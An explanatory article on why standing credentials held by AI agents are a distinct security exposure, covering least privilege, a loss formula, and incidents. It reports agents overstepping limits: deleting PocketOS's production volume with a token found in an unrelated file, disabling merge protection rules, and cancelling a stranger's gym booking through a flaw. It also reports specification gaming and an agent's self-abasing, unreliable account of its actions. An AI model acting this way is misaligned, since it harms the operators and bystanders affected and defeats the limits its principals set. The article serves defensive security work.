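# Standing access held by AI agents: why it is a distinct security exposure and how to limit it

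## AI agents, service accounts and the access they hold

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that receives a goal and chooses its own steps towards it, using tools and credentials. Organisations use agents to answer customers, write and release code, sort email and chase payments, all of which require access to the organisation's systems. Often nobody withdraws that access when the task is done, so the agent keeps a key to the code store, a login for the finance system or permission to use somebody's mailbox. Security specialists call this standing access. Ordinary programs have held it for decades, but it is arguably a different kind of exposure when an agent holds it.

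### How a program gets into a database

Suppose a company has a small program that runs at two every morning, reads the invoice database and emails the accounts team a list of customers who are late in paying. To connect to the database, the program first sends its identity, which is the name "invoice-report". Then it sends a password, which the database compares with its own record. This check is called authentication. It establishes only that the program has the right password, but the database treats any program that sends that name and password as "invoice-report".

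The next step is authorisation, in which the database looks up what "invoice-report" may do. An administrator has given the account permission only to read the invoices table, so it can read invoices but cannot change them or open the payroll table. Finally, the database logs the time, the account's name and what the account read.

The password here is one kind of credential, which is any password, key, token or certificate that a system accepts as grounds for access. Programs often use the other kinds. An API key is a long string of characters that a service issues to a program, which then sends it with every request. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which programs make requests of one another.) Tokens are similar but usually also carry information, such as what they can be used for and when they expire. A bearer token works for whoever presents it. NIST's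 *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, points out that neither static API keys nor bearer tokens prove identity, because anyone who gets hold of one can use it. A program with a certificate instead uses a secret key to answer a challenge, so it never has to send the key.

OAuth is a standard that lets a person give one application access to their account on another service without sharing the password. When the person clicks "allow", the service issues the application a token, and the permission behind that token is called an OAuth grant. A role is a named set of permissions, such as "finance reader", that an administrator can attach to many accounts at once. It determines what an account can do after logging in with a credential, but doesn't itself let anyone log in.

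### Standing access and just-in-time access

"Invoice-report" runs for perhaps a minute a night, but its permission to read invoices stays in force all day, including weekends and holidays. If nobody closes the account, the permission will last for years after the accounts team has stopped reading the list. This access is called standing because it stays in force between tasks.

Under just-in-time access, the account would have no permissions between runs. At two o'clock, the program would request read access to the invoices table. A separate system would check the request against a rule or refer it to a person, then grant access for, say, ten minutes if it was approved. Someone who copied the program's password at noon could log in but couldn't read the table unless they also got a request approved. The account would still have a standing right to request access, so the security gain depends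 on how strictly the approving system checks requests.

A permission can outlast the credential used to exercise it, so access can be standing even when each access token is short-lived. Many OAuth access tokens expire within an hour or so, but the application often also holds a refresh token that it can use to get new ones, and the person's grant then continues until somebody revokes it.

The principle of least privilege is that an account should hold only the permissions its work needs. The permissions of "invoice-report" are well limited in what they cover but poorly limited in when they apply. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners). The guidance treats time as part of least privilege, advising organisations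 to limit permissions to the exact resources, operations and timeframes that a job requires. However, according to the NIST post, just-in-time access is still far from universal, even as newer security designs that assume it have spread.

### From service accounts to agents

"Invoice-report" is a service account, an account for a program rather than a person. Traditionally, the program runs fixed code. An administrator creates the account, a programmer puts its credential into the program's settings, and the program sends the same few queries every night until someone rewrites it. A colleague could learn what the account was for by reading the code.

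*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of how organisations identify agents, cites an analysis of 27 million "non-human identities", the industry term for identities that belong to software or machines. That analysis found 144 of them in business systems for every human identity.

Suppose the company replaces the nightly program with an agent and tells it to find out why customers are paying late and reduce the overdue total. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list the components of such a system, and most are easy to identify in this example.

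- The goal is the instruction itself. The agencies' own example is "minimise downtime for this server".
- The model is usually a large language model, software trained on a vast body of text, which takes in the goal and the situation and produces a next step.
- Tools are the things the agent can operate: a database query, a search of customer contracts, a program that sends email.
- Privileges are the permissions that decide which of those operations will succeed.
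- Memory holds material from earlier steps or earlier days, such as a note that one customer has disputed three invoices in a row.

The agencies also list the information the agent receives and the metrics its designers use to judge it. A designer can set triggers that start the agent working under certain conditions without anyone asking. Some agents can create other agents to handle part of a job.

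To use a tool, the model normally produces a request, and ordinary software around it attaches the credential, makes the call and returns the result, so the model does not log in to anything itself. The model then produces another request. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST paper (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), notes that this exchange can repeat several times within a single task. The invoice agent might read the overdue invoices, search the contracts of the worst payers and draft reminders on Monday, then start with the contracts on Tuesday. Its credentials are the same API keys, tokens, grants and roles that any other program would use.

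### Whose name goes in the log

The company still has to decide how the agent will access the database. One way is to give it its own account, called "collections-agent", say, with its own credential and permissions. Anyone reading the database log can then tell the agent's queries from an employee's, and an administrator can stop the agent by closing that account without affecting anything else. In official guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell developers to build each agent this way, as a "distinct principal", a party that other systems can recognise separately, with its own keys or certificates.

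Even when an agent has its own name, a log entry for "collections-agent" doesn't show who set its task, which is why the NIST post calls for linking the agent's identity to that of the person or system operating it. Some tokens can identify both the person whose authority is being used and the "actor" using it. As Otsuka and colleagues observe, the same agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances, and unless the company also identifies each one, an investigator may know which agent made a query but not which instance.

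Alternatively, the company can reuse an account it already has. Someone gives the agent the password for "invoice-report", or an API key that several programs share, and it can start work the same afternoon. Every query is then logged under the shared name. If "invoice-report" reads every invoice since 2015 one night, the log alone doesn't show whether the queries came from the old program, the agent, or a third program whose owner borrowed the key last year. Sharing credentials this way appears to be common. Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, while only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities. Both figures come from an industry survey that they cite, and a single organisation may well do both, so the numbers give only a rough idea.

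An agent can also work under a person's login. Maria Jones in accounts might type her password into the agent's settings, or run the agent on her laptop, where it can do whatever her login allows. The log shows "m.jones" whether she or the agent acted. According to the NIST post, people handing their own credentials to agents has quickly become common, and it undermines non-repudiation, which is the ability to show afterwards that a particular party took an action, so that the party cannot credibly deny it. Losing that ability can be serious in finance and health care, the two fields the post mentions. If a payment goes to the wrong supplier, Jones may truthfully say that she never approved it, and the company has no record that could confirm or refute her account.

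An OAuth grant is a milder version of the same arrangement. Jones gives the agent access to her mailbox without sharing her password, and the mail service can identify the application it issued the token to. Whether the log shows the application's name beside hers depends on the service.

### An unsettled problem for standards bodies

Official bodies are still working out what an agent's identity should contain, even though agents are advised to have their own. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues wrote a concept paper for the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds worked examples of security practice from commercial products. Their draft proposes a project and invites comment. They ask what information an agent's identity needs, whether it should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software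 or one organisation. They also ask what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how its keys should be issued and revoked.

Some of the paper's questions are less obvious. An agent may combine unremarkable records from several sources into something sensitive, and the paper asks how to classify the combined result, or decide whether the person who requested it may see it. It also asks how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, and how to keep a tamper-proof record of its actions. The initial project is deliberately limited to agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation has some control, and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources.

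The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference session in November 2026. The notice still describes the NCCoE demonstration as "planned", and the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the paper had "AI". Meanwhile, NIST finalised guidelines on protecting tokens in September (NIST, 2026) and followed its August post with a second, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), in October.

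Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). The subject also kept coming up at the San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, though much of the discussion was not particularly new, according to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* by Flanagan (2026), a digital identity specialist.

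Sources disagree about how much of the problem is new. The NIST post treats most of it as old identity problems coming back, and existing standards as the foundation for solving them. Otsuka and colleagues argue that identity systems made for humans cannot be extended to cover agents and that the infrastructure must be designed from first principles. The two positions are probably closer than they sound. Otsuka and colleagues rate the existing methods for authenticating running software as ready for use, and they find the worst gaps in delegation, where one agent passes authority to another, which passes it on again. The NIST post says that the existing standards will have to evolve.

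To apply least privilege to standing access, an administrator has to work out in advance what an account's job requires. "invoice-report" needed access to only one table. In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how to determine this for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

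## Why an agent's access is not like a service account's

If nobody can say in advance which actions an agent will need, nobody can be sure which of its permissions it will use. The case for treating an agent's standing access as a separate exposure starts from that uncertainty. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Accounts usually hold more permissions than their work needs.
2. Fixed code uses only the permissions its programmer wrote it to use.
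3. An agent may use any permission it holds, if doing so seems to serve its goal.
4. Therefore, permissions that lay idle under a script can come into use under an agent, without any intruder.

Excess authority means the actions that an account's permissions allow but its task does not need. If a careless administrator had let the "invoice-report" account change invoices as well as read them, the old program would still never have changed one, because none of its code does so. The agent that replaced it might, because it has instructions to reduce the overdue total, and cancelling a few hundred old invoices would do that quickly.

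### How well the premises hold

Few security specialists would dispute that accounts tend to hold more permissions than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites two measurements. Microsoft, which sells tools for managing permissions, found in 2023 that identities in cloud systems used only 1% of the permissions they held. A 2022 study of 447,000 automated jobs on GitHub, a site where programmers store and build code, found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. Both figures date from before agents were common. An account may need a permission it rarely uses, such as one for restoring a backup once every three years, but a generous allowance for rare jobs would still leave a lot of excess.

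Broad standing access persists, according to Parkinson and colleagues, because its holders never use most of it, so it causes no noticeable trouble. Agents add another reason, because the access they need changes from job to job. In the paper's main example, a programmer connects a coding agent to GitHub with an older type of token that covers everything the programmer can reach. The agent can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every one of the programmer's repositories (the folders that hold a project's code). It needs just two of those tools, both read-only, to summarise the open issues in one repository. A narrower token would do for that job, but later jobs may involve repairing code or working in a different repository, so it is tempting to issue the broad token once and leave it in place.

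The second premise is close to being true by definition, leaving aside bugs and break-ins. *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026), a post by the identity software vendor Okta, describes the code itself as a service account's security boundary. In effect, a scripted account is limited by both its permissions and its code, and the code is usually much the tighter limit. An administrator who granted too much access avoided trouble because the program used so little of it. When an agent takes over the account, the model's judgement replaces the limit set by the code.

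An agent may use any of the access it holds, though it will not necessarily use all of it. NIST warns in its August post that agents can "unpredictably seek, probe, and execute multiple paths" towards a goal, and may use unexpected tools or data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they cause reboots. The agent would be using a permission it held, in pursuit of the goal it was given. Tests such as *FORTIS* (2026) show this tendency without any attacker present, though it varies a great deal between models. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) found that six of eleven models used a needlessly powerful tool in over 30% of cases, while the best did so in under 10%.

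Some evidence also supports this conclusion. *Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker* (Zorz, 2026) reports figures from Pluto Security, a vendor that monitors how companies use AI. Pluto rated 74,037 findings from September and October as medium risk or worse. In 55% of them, an agent endangered data or systems by using tools it legitimately held. Prompt injection, in which an agent is hijacked because it treats text it reads as instructions, accounted for under 1%. In one case, a developer asked a coding agent to merge a change into a project, but the project's protection rules blocked the merge. The agent switched the rules off, merged the change and switched them on again.

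These are a vendor's own ratings, and they don't measure how often agents go wrong overall. A successful hijack may also be harder to spot than a clumsy shortcut. The 55% probably includes agents that misused a tool their task required, which is a different problem from excess authority. The data fit the conclusion well enough, but they count risky behaviour rather than losses, so they can't show how much damage results.

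### What excess authority costs

The argument can be put more exactly. Let P be the set of actions an agent's permissions allow, N the set its task needs, and X the rest of P, which is the excess authority. Suppose the agent carries out n tasks a year. For each action x in X, let q(x) be the chance per task that the agent takes it, and L(x) the average cost when it does. Then:

**Expected yearly loss = n × Σ q(x) L(x), summed over every action x in X**

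For a script, leaving aside bugs and break-ins, q(x) is zero for every action in X, so the sum stays zero however large X grows. This is why service accounts could accumulate excess permissions for years with little apparent harm. For an agent, q(x) may be tiny, but no line of code makes it zero.

Suppose a company's agent handles 50,000 tasks a year and has an excess permission that would let it delete the customer database, at a cost of $2 million. If the chance of a deletion is 1 in 100,000 per task, the expected loss from this permission is 50,000 × 1/100,000 × $2 million, or $1 million a year. If the tasks are independent, about 61% of years would pass without a deletion, and the others would cost $2 million or more. There is a 22% chance of three years in a row without a deletion, during which the permission would look harmless.

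Other writers use similar formulas. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists giving their own views, adapt the formula banks use for bad loans. They multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", meaning how much the action can reach. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which deals with people misusing AI, multiplies yearly attempts by the chance of success and the harm, then adds the results for the different routes. Adding them is valid even when one failure makes another more likely, as *CASEL* (2026) points out for the successive steps of a single agent. Linked failures change how widely the yearly totals vary, but not their average.

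N changes from task to task, so *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) defines excess-authority errors relative to the requested task. In the GitHub example, writing code is excess while the agent summarises issues but necessary an hour later when it repairs the build. If an agent's work varies, q(x) has to mean the chance, averaged over all tasks, that it takes x in a task that doesn't call for it. The formula leaves out losses from actions in N, such as the invoice agent sending a correct reminder to the wrong customer.

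### Why removing a permission is different from improving the model

In practice, nobody knows q or L precisely. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied how an insurer might price losses caused by agents. They note that there is no history of settled claims yet, and that the same action may be harmless for one customer and ruinous for another. Nagaraj and Lee write that estimates of how often agents act harmfully are unstable and based on little data, partly because attackers work to invalidate them.

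Testing gives only a loose upper bound on q. If the invented company ran 1,000 test tasks without a deletion, it could say with 95% confidence only that q was below about 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times the figure in the example. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tasks without a deletion. That is six years of the agent's normal work, and the company would probably have changed the model several times by then.

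Estimates of L can also mislead if they come only from ordinary mishaps. Nagaraj and Lee observe that an attack can make a harmful action more likely, widen its reach and hamper recovery at the same time, so multiplying separate averages understates the result. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, attackers triggered 3% of all episodes but 98% of the worst 1%. The largest losses might therefore involve an attacker, even though excess authority can do damage without one.

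Removing permission x from P avoids the estimation problem, because its term in the sum becomes zero whatever the model does. Noyan (2026) likewise argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that an agent cannot misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons. Better training or stricter instructions can lower q, but the next model may raise it again. Nagaraj and Lee similarly argue that deleting a dangerous ability works against attackers however skilled they become, whereas detection has to keep up with them.

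Okta, which sells this kind of control, ran a small demonstration. Its staff had an agent investigate a server with read-only access, then asked it to examine the memory of a running program, which it wasn't permitted to do. After a few attempts they got the model to try, but the server's policy blocked it.

P has to include every route to the action. Parkinson and colleagues count everything an agent can cause to happen, directly or through any credential or tool it can reach, as its effective access. If the company removes the delete permission from the agent's own account but leaves an administrator's key in a file the agent can read, deletion is still in P. NIST warns that agents may find "orphaned credentials", keys that no longer have an owner, and use them to gain more access.

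Second, someone has to know where X ends and N begins. Noyan tested automatic limits on office tasks at an imaginary company with six departments. Compared with granting everything, limits set by department removed 27.9% of the severity-weighted exposure. Adding limits set by task raised that to 84.4%, but about a fifth of the tasks then lost at least one permission they needed. An agent that can't finish its work also costs money, and its users will press for broader access.

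### Four holders of the same key

Like agents and unlike scripts, employees choose their own actions, and so does an intruder who has stolen a key. The table compares all four, assuming they hold the same permissions.

| | Scripted service account | Employee | Intruder with a stolen key | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the actions? | The programmer, in advance | The employee, within a job | The intruder | The model, step by step, towards a goal someone else set |
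| Can text redirect the holder? | Only through a flaw in the code | Sometimes, as when a fake email fools someone | Rarely; the intruder has a purpose of their own | Yes, including text in material it reads for its work |
| Do sanctions deter it? | No, but it makes no choices to deter | Usually | Weakly, if the intruder expects to stay hidden | No |
| How fast does it act? | At machine speed, repeating the same few steps | At human speed | At human speed, or faster with automated tools | At machine speed, with steps that vary |

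The agent's column resembles the intruder's more than the service account's. An intruder with a stolen bearer token can take every action in P and will look through them for something useful. An agent with a goal may do the same. But the agent doesn't have to break in, because the company gave it a key, and unlike most intruders it normally means no harm. That makes it less dangerous on any given day, but the company can't respond by locking it out, because it wants the agent to do the work.

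Organisations rely on sanctions to limit how staff use their access, even when they don't write them down. A clerk who could open the payroll file usually doesn't, partly from decency and partly because someone might check. Parkinson and colleagues describe an earlier access system that gave staff a budget for risky access and expected them to use it sparingly, since anyone who used it up quickly was more likely to be audited. That incentive would not work on an agent, which "has no fear of audit", so the system itself has to enforce the limit. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, adds that an agent can't attend ethics training or be disciplined. The people who deploy it can, which is one reason to record who they are.

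### Objections

The most authoritative objection comes from NIST, which holds that most of these problems are decades old. Its August post covers shared credentials, keys that never expire, overly broad access, and approval requests so frequent that people click "allow" without reading. In an opinion piece, *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, Cosgrove (2026) similarly argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit.

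This describes the first premise correctly. Excess authority is an old problem, and organisations created nearly all of it themselves. But NIST also treats agents as different from other programs. The post says that agentic AI "generates novel IAM challenges" (IAM is identity and access management), and its warning about agents that probe several paths to a goal would not apply to "invoice-report". Booth and colleagues also ask how standards might need to adapt to "new security risks or paradigms" that agents introduce. NIST's position seems to be that the behaviour is partly new and the remedies mostly old, which is consistent with the four-step argument.

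The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners raise a different objection. They want organisations to manage agents within their existing cyber security frameworks, on the grounds that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems". This is good advice about who should manage agents, since a separate discipline would presumably exclude the people who understand permissions. But it doesn't imply that the risk is the same, and the agencies write that the risks of agents extend beyond those of traditional software and that governance designed for people doesn't always carry over.

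Their practical advice is stricter than the discussion of existing frameworks might suggest. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, never grant them broad or unrestricted access, and consider whether a simpler solution would work or whether the task is needed at all. Until security practices and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. In the formula, limiting agents to low-risk tasks reduces L and restricting their access reduces X, and neither step requires a good estimate of q. The invoice agent arguably already goes beyond what they advise, because it has access to contracts and customer records.

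Scripts fail too, sometimes catastrophically. A single mistyped folder name can wipe a disk at machine speed with nobody watching, which counts against the second premise as stated. But a bug usually misapplies a permission the code already uses, such as by deleting the wrong records in a program written to delete records. It seldom causes the code to use a new one. A bug can also be found before the program runs, and it normally recurs under the same conditions until someone fixes it. An agent may act differently on two occasions when its instructions look identical, as the Five Eyes agencies note. However, an agent might also notice that the folder looks wrong and stop, which a script won't do unless someone anticipated that case, so it isn't obvious that replacing a bad script with a good agent makes a company less safe overall.

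The comparison with employees is harder to answer. Employees pursue goals, hold far too much access and take shortcuts, yet businesses survive. They also steal, take bribes and bear grudges. For many actions, some restrained models could well have a lower q than a tired employee. The objection therefore holds against the claim that agents are always worse.

Agents differ from clerks in how q stays low and in how failures are distributed. A company hires, trains, pays and can dismiss its clerks, but it usually rents its model, and the model's restraint comes largely from training that another firm did and may change. Agents running on one model are also likely to share weaknesses, whereas clerks make different mistakes. Nagaraj and Lee find that such a fleet earns "essentially no diversification credit", the benefit a bank gets from lending to many unrelated borrowers. Their result comes from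 a mathematical model with assumed numbers, but the mechanism is plausible.

### New in kind, or an old weakness made worse

A hypothetical case from Bradshaw helps to distinguish an agent's access from a service account's. A company in a hurry gives an AI purchasing agent an existing service account with broad permissions and lets the agent run unattended. Two weeks later, auditors find that it has placed orders outside company policy and renewed contracts at outdated prices. It has also changed suppliers' bank details while trying to correct some data, and the finance system approved the changes automatically.

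Companies reused accounts, granted broad permissions and kept long-lived credentials well before they had agents, and an auditor would have criticised all three in a scripted system. The agent makes these weaknesses worse because it works quickly across several systems, and its actions are varied and hard to review. Okta argues from cases like this that agents require stricter use of existing tools and a better record of identity, rather than new tools. Okta sells those tools, so it has an interest in saying this, but NIST makes a similar claim.

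The bank details case is different because the agent chose that step itself, based on a general aim and a permission that seemed to help. No programmer wrote the step, no thief stole the account, and no employee decided to take the risk. An agent differs in kind from a service account because it decides what to use its credential for, and because ordinary wording in an email can change what it tries to do even when its software has no bug. The difference from an employee is smaller. Employees also use discretion and fall for false messages, but the threat of sanctions restrains them somewhat, and they work slowly enough for a colleague to step in.

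Fixing the old weaknesses first would remove much of the excess authority, leaving the agent fewer permissions to use at its own discretion. The company would still have to decide what to do about the permissions the agent needs. A purchasing agent, for example, has to be able to place orders, and some of those orders may be wrong.

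## Incidents in which agents used access in unintended ways

Agents in real companies have done things comparable to what Bradshaw's hypothetical purchasing agent did. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The incident is one of the most fully documented, because the firm's founder and its hosting provider both published detailed accounts.

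### The PocketOS deletion

The founder, Jer Crane, gave his account on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent belonged to the coding tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate version of the system where programmers try out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch, meaning roughly that a login it was using wasn't the one the system expected.

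The agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the block of storage where a database keeps its files. The volume was at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems, so the agent searched for a credential that Railway would accept. It found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services. The agent used it to send a single request to delete the volume, and Railway's API carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds.

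The volume held production data, the live records customers rely on, and Railway kept its backups in the same volume. The newest other copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

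Railway eventually recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April reporting this and describes the recovery as apparently complete. PocketOS suffered about three days of disruption and a lot of manual work, but apparently no permanent loss of data. In an earlier case, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, said that an agent from the coding company Replit had deleted a live database during an experiment. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Replit's chief executive called the incident "unacceptable" and said the data had been restored.

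Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's version of the PocketOS deletion. He agrees with Crane about what the agent did, although Railway presumably had to rely on Crane for what happened on PocketOS's own machines. He and Crane disagree about the token and the backups.

Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything, and that users have been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens already existed, including some confined to one project or environment, and that PocketOS had the broadest type. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. Apart from a separate OAuth arrangement for outside applications, the narrower tokens he describes limit where a token works but apparently not which operations it can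 perform. PocketOS could have confined the token to one project, but the token might still have been able to delete that project's volumes.

Crane believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume. Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. The recovery suggests that a copy survived somewhere. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything, so he had to run his business as though the data was gone.

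### Would a script or an employee have done the same?

The outage had four causes: the agent chose to delete a volume, the token allowed it, the API didn't require confirmation, and the backups were stored in the same place as the data. If any one of these had been different, PocketOS would probably have lost little or nothing.

Unlike the agent, a script doing the same staging task would have reported an error at the mismatch and stopped, because its programmer is unlikely to have told it to search unrelated files for another key. A careful employee would also have stopped, or asked a colleague. A hurried employee might have tried deleting something, but would probably have checked which volume it was first.

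The token's excess permission mattered only because the agent chose to use it. A script that manages web addresses would not have used it. Crane says PocketOS did not know the token could delete a database. An employee who thinks a token is for web addresses has no reason to try deleting a database with it, whereas an agent can find out what a token allows by trying it.

In Crane's account, the token became part of the agent's effective access because somebody left it in a file that the agent could read, not because anybody gave it to the agent. A list of the credentials that PocketOS had deliberately given the agent would presumably not have included it. John Gallagher of Viakoo, a security vendor, described the incident differently, saying that the agent "was handed the keys", according to *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026).

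The API had no confirmation step, and Abdelwahab writes that it treated the agent's request like one from any automated program, so a script containing the wrong volume number would have destroyed the database just as fast. An employee using Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion before it took effect. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. Crane also wants a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, since an agent that can send a delete request can probably also type the volume's name.

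Because the backups were stored with the data, a faulty script, an employee's mistake or a damaged volume could also have made both unavailable at once. In the loss formula, the agent's choice raised the chance of a deletion above zero, while the lack of a delay and the location of the backups increased the damage it would do. Most of what went wrong at PocketOS was therefore the kind of old weakness that NIST describes, and it had apparently caused the company no trouble until an agent found the token.

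### Why the "confession" is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had "violated every principle" it was given. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether the volume was shared or reading Railway's documentation. Many reports quoted the reply as a confession.

A language model answers a question like Crane's as it answers any other, by producing text that fits what came before. The conversation presumably included the agent's actions, its rules and a question from a user who had just lost his database. An admission of guilt fits that context well, whatever led to the deletion. The model may have written notes as it worked, but it has little or no access to the computation behind an earlier choice, so its explanation is largely a reconstruction. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says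 an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* also advises readers to be skeptical of the details the chatbot reported about itself.

Investigators could check parts of the reply against a full log, which would show whether anyone asked for a deletion and whether the agent opened Railway's documentation. The log might not show whether the agent really assumed that the deletion would affect only staging. That assumption matters most for explaining the event, because if the agent made it, the agent was mistaken about which data was at stake rather than willing to destroy live data.

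The agent also seems to have confessed to breaking more rules than it did. The rule it quotes against destructive actions covers "git commands", instructions to the software that tracks versions of a project's code. A request to Railway isn't a git command. The deletion plainly went against the spirit of the rule, but an agent that says it broke every principle may just be agreeing with an angry user.

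The agent apparently already had an instruction not to guess, since its reply opens by quoting it in capital letters. A company that took the confession at face value and added such an instruction would be relying on a measure that apparently failed here. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", which holds whether or not the agent described its reasons correctly.

### The gym's waiting list

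At PocketOS, the agent used a token that had permission to delete volumes. In a case that ABC News reported in Australia on 10 August 2026, an agent did things the service's rules forbade but its software didn't prevent.

*AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot* (Sharma, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to book a man's morning gym classes. It found a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes months earlier than the gym allowed. The man, identified only as Andrew, was using OpenClaw, open-source software that lets an AI model operate websites, calendars and email, and was reportedly running it on Claude.

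Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked the agent whether it could move him up. The agent tried cancelling the place of the person at the top of the list, and the cancellation went through. "So, you've moved from #4 to #3 already," it told him, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. Andrew asked it to put the other person back, but it couldn't. It apologised and said it should have used a "dry-run approach", meaning a test that changes nothing, according to The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*.

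According to the agent, the booking system didn't check whether customers were authorised to cancel the particular reservations they cancelled. Andrew had presumably given the agent only an ordinary customer's access, which is about as narrow as such access gets, so applying least privilege at his end would have made little difference. The excess authority came from the gym's system. An organisation whose agents use outside services has the same problem, because its own permission settings don't show what a badly built service will let those agents do.

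A simple booking script would have kept trying to reserve the class. A person could have found the flaw, but few gym-goers test the gym's software for missing checks, and fewer would remove a stranger from the list. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology at the Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the AI didn't create the weakness but "simply found it faster than a human ever would".

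The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate published a note (ASD, 2026) connecting the case with specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves its objective but conflicts with what the user intended. Andrew did move up the list, as he wanted. ASD repeats its advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks, this time for individuals, and recommends that a person approve agents' actions, particularly when they may affect other users. But most people would probably have considered booking a gym class low-risk, so the advice on low-risk tasks might not have stopped Andrew from using an agent.

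There is less evidence for this incident than for PocketOS, mainly what Andrew told ABC News and his exchange with the agent. ASD's note refers to the ABC report rather than to any investigation of its own. Many readers were suspicious because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the exact model wasn't specified and that the latest models from leading companies "will usually reject such kinds of behaviour". Still, nothing in the story is technically unlikely, and the result made the product look bad.

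### Cases at Amazon and Meta

Amazon disputes the role an AI agent played in a December 2025 outage at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, the *Financial Times* cited four people familiar with the matter, who described a 13-hour interruption. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that Amazon's AI tools had an operator's permissions and that no second person had to approve their changes.

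In a public rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company said the same issue could have arisen with any developer tool or manual action. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS.

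The two versions are compatible on the main point. A misconfigured role determines what can be deleted, but a person or a tool still has to decide to delete it, and Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that Kiro made that decision. Amazon is right that any tool with the same role could have caused the same damage, but a script or a careful engineer might not have. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which adds a second person's judgement as well as correcting the permissions.

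Meta confirmed in March 2026 that an engineer had followed faulty guidance from an internal agent and made sensitive company and user data visible to employees who should not have seen it. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the exposure lasted about two hours. The agent had reportedly posted its advice on an internal forum without approval, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*. If so, the only access it misused was the ability to post a message. The engineer exposed the data using their own permissions, so removing the agent's access to sensitive data would not have prevented the incident.

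### How often it happens

The PocketOS case shows that an agent can do serious damage with a credential nobody meant it to use, even with no attacker involved. These incidents can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar tasks agents have completed without trouble.

Published cases are also an unrepresentative sample. People write about deleted databases, but when an agent uses an unrelated token to finish a job, its user is satisfied and may never find out. A deletion that can be undone within 48 hours may go unreported. Misuse under a person's login may also be mistaken for that person's own actions.

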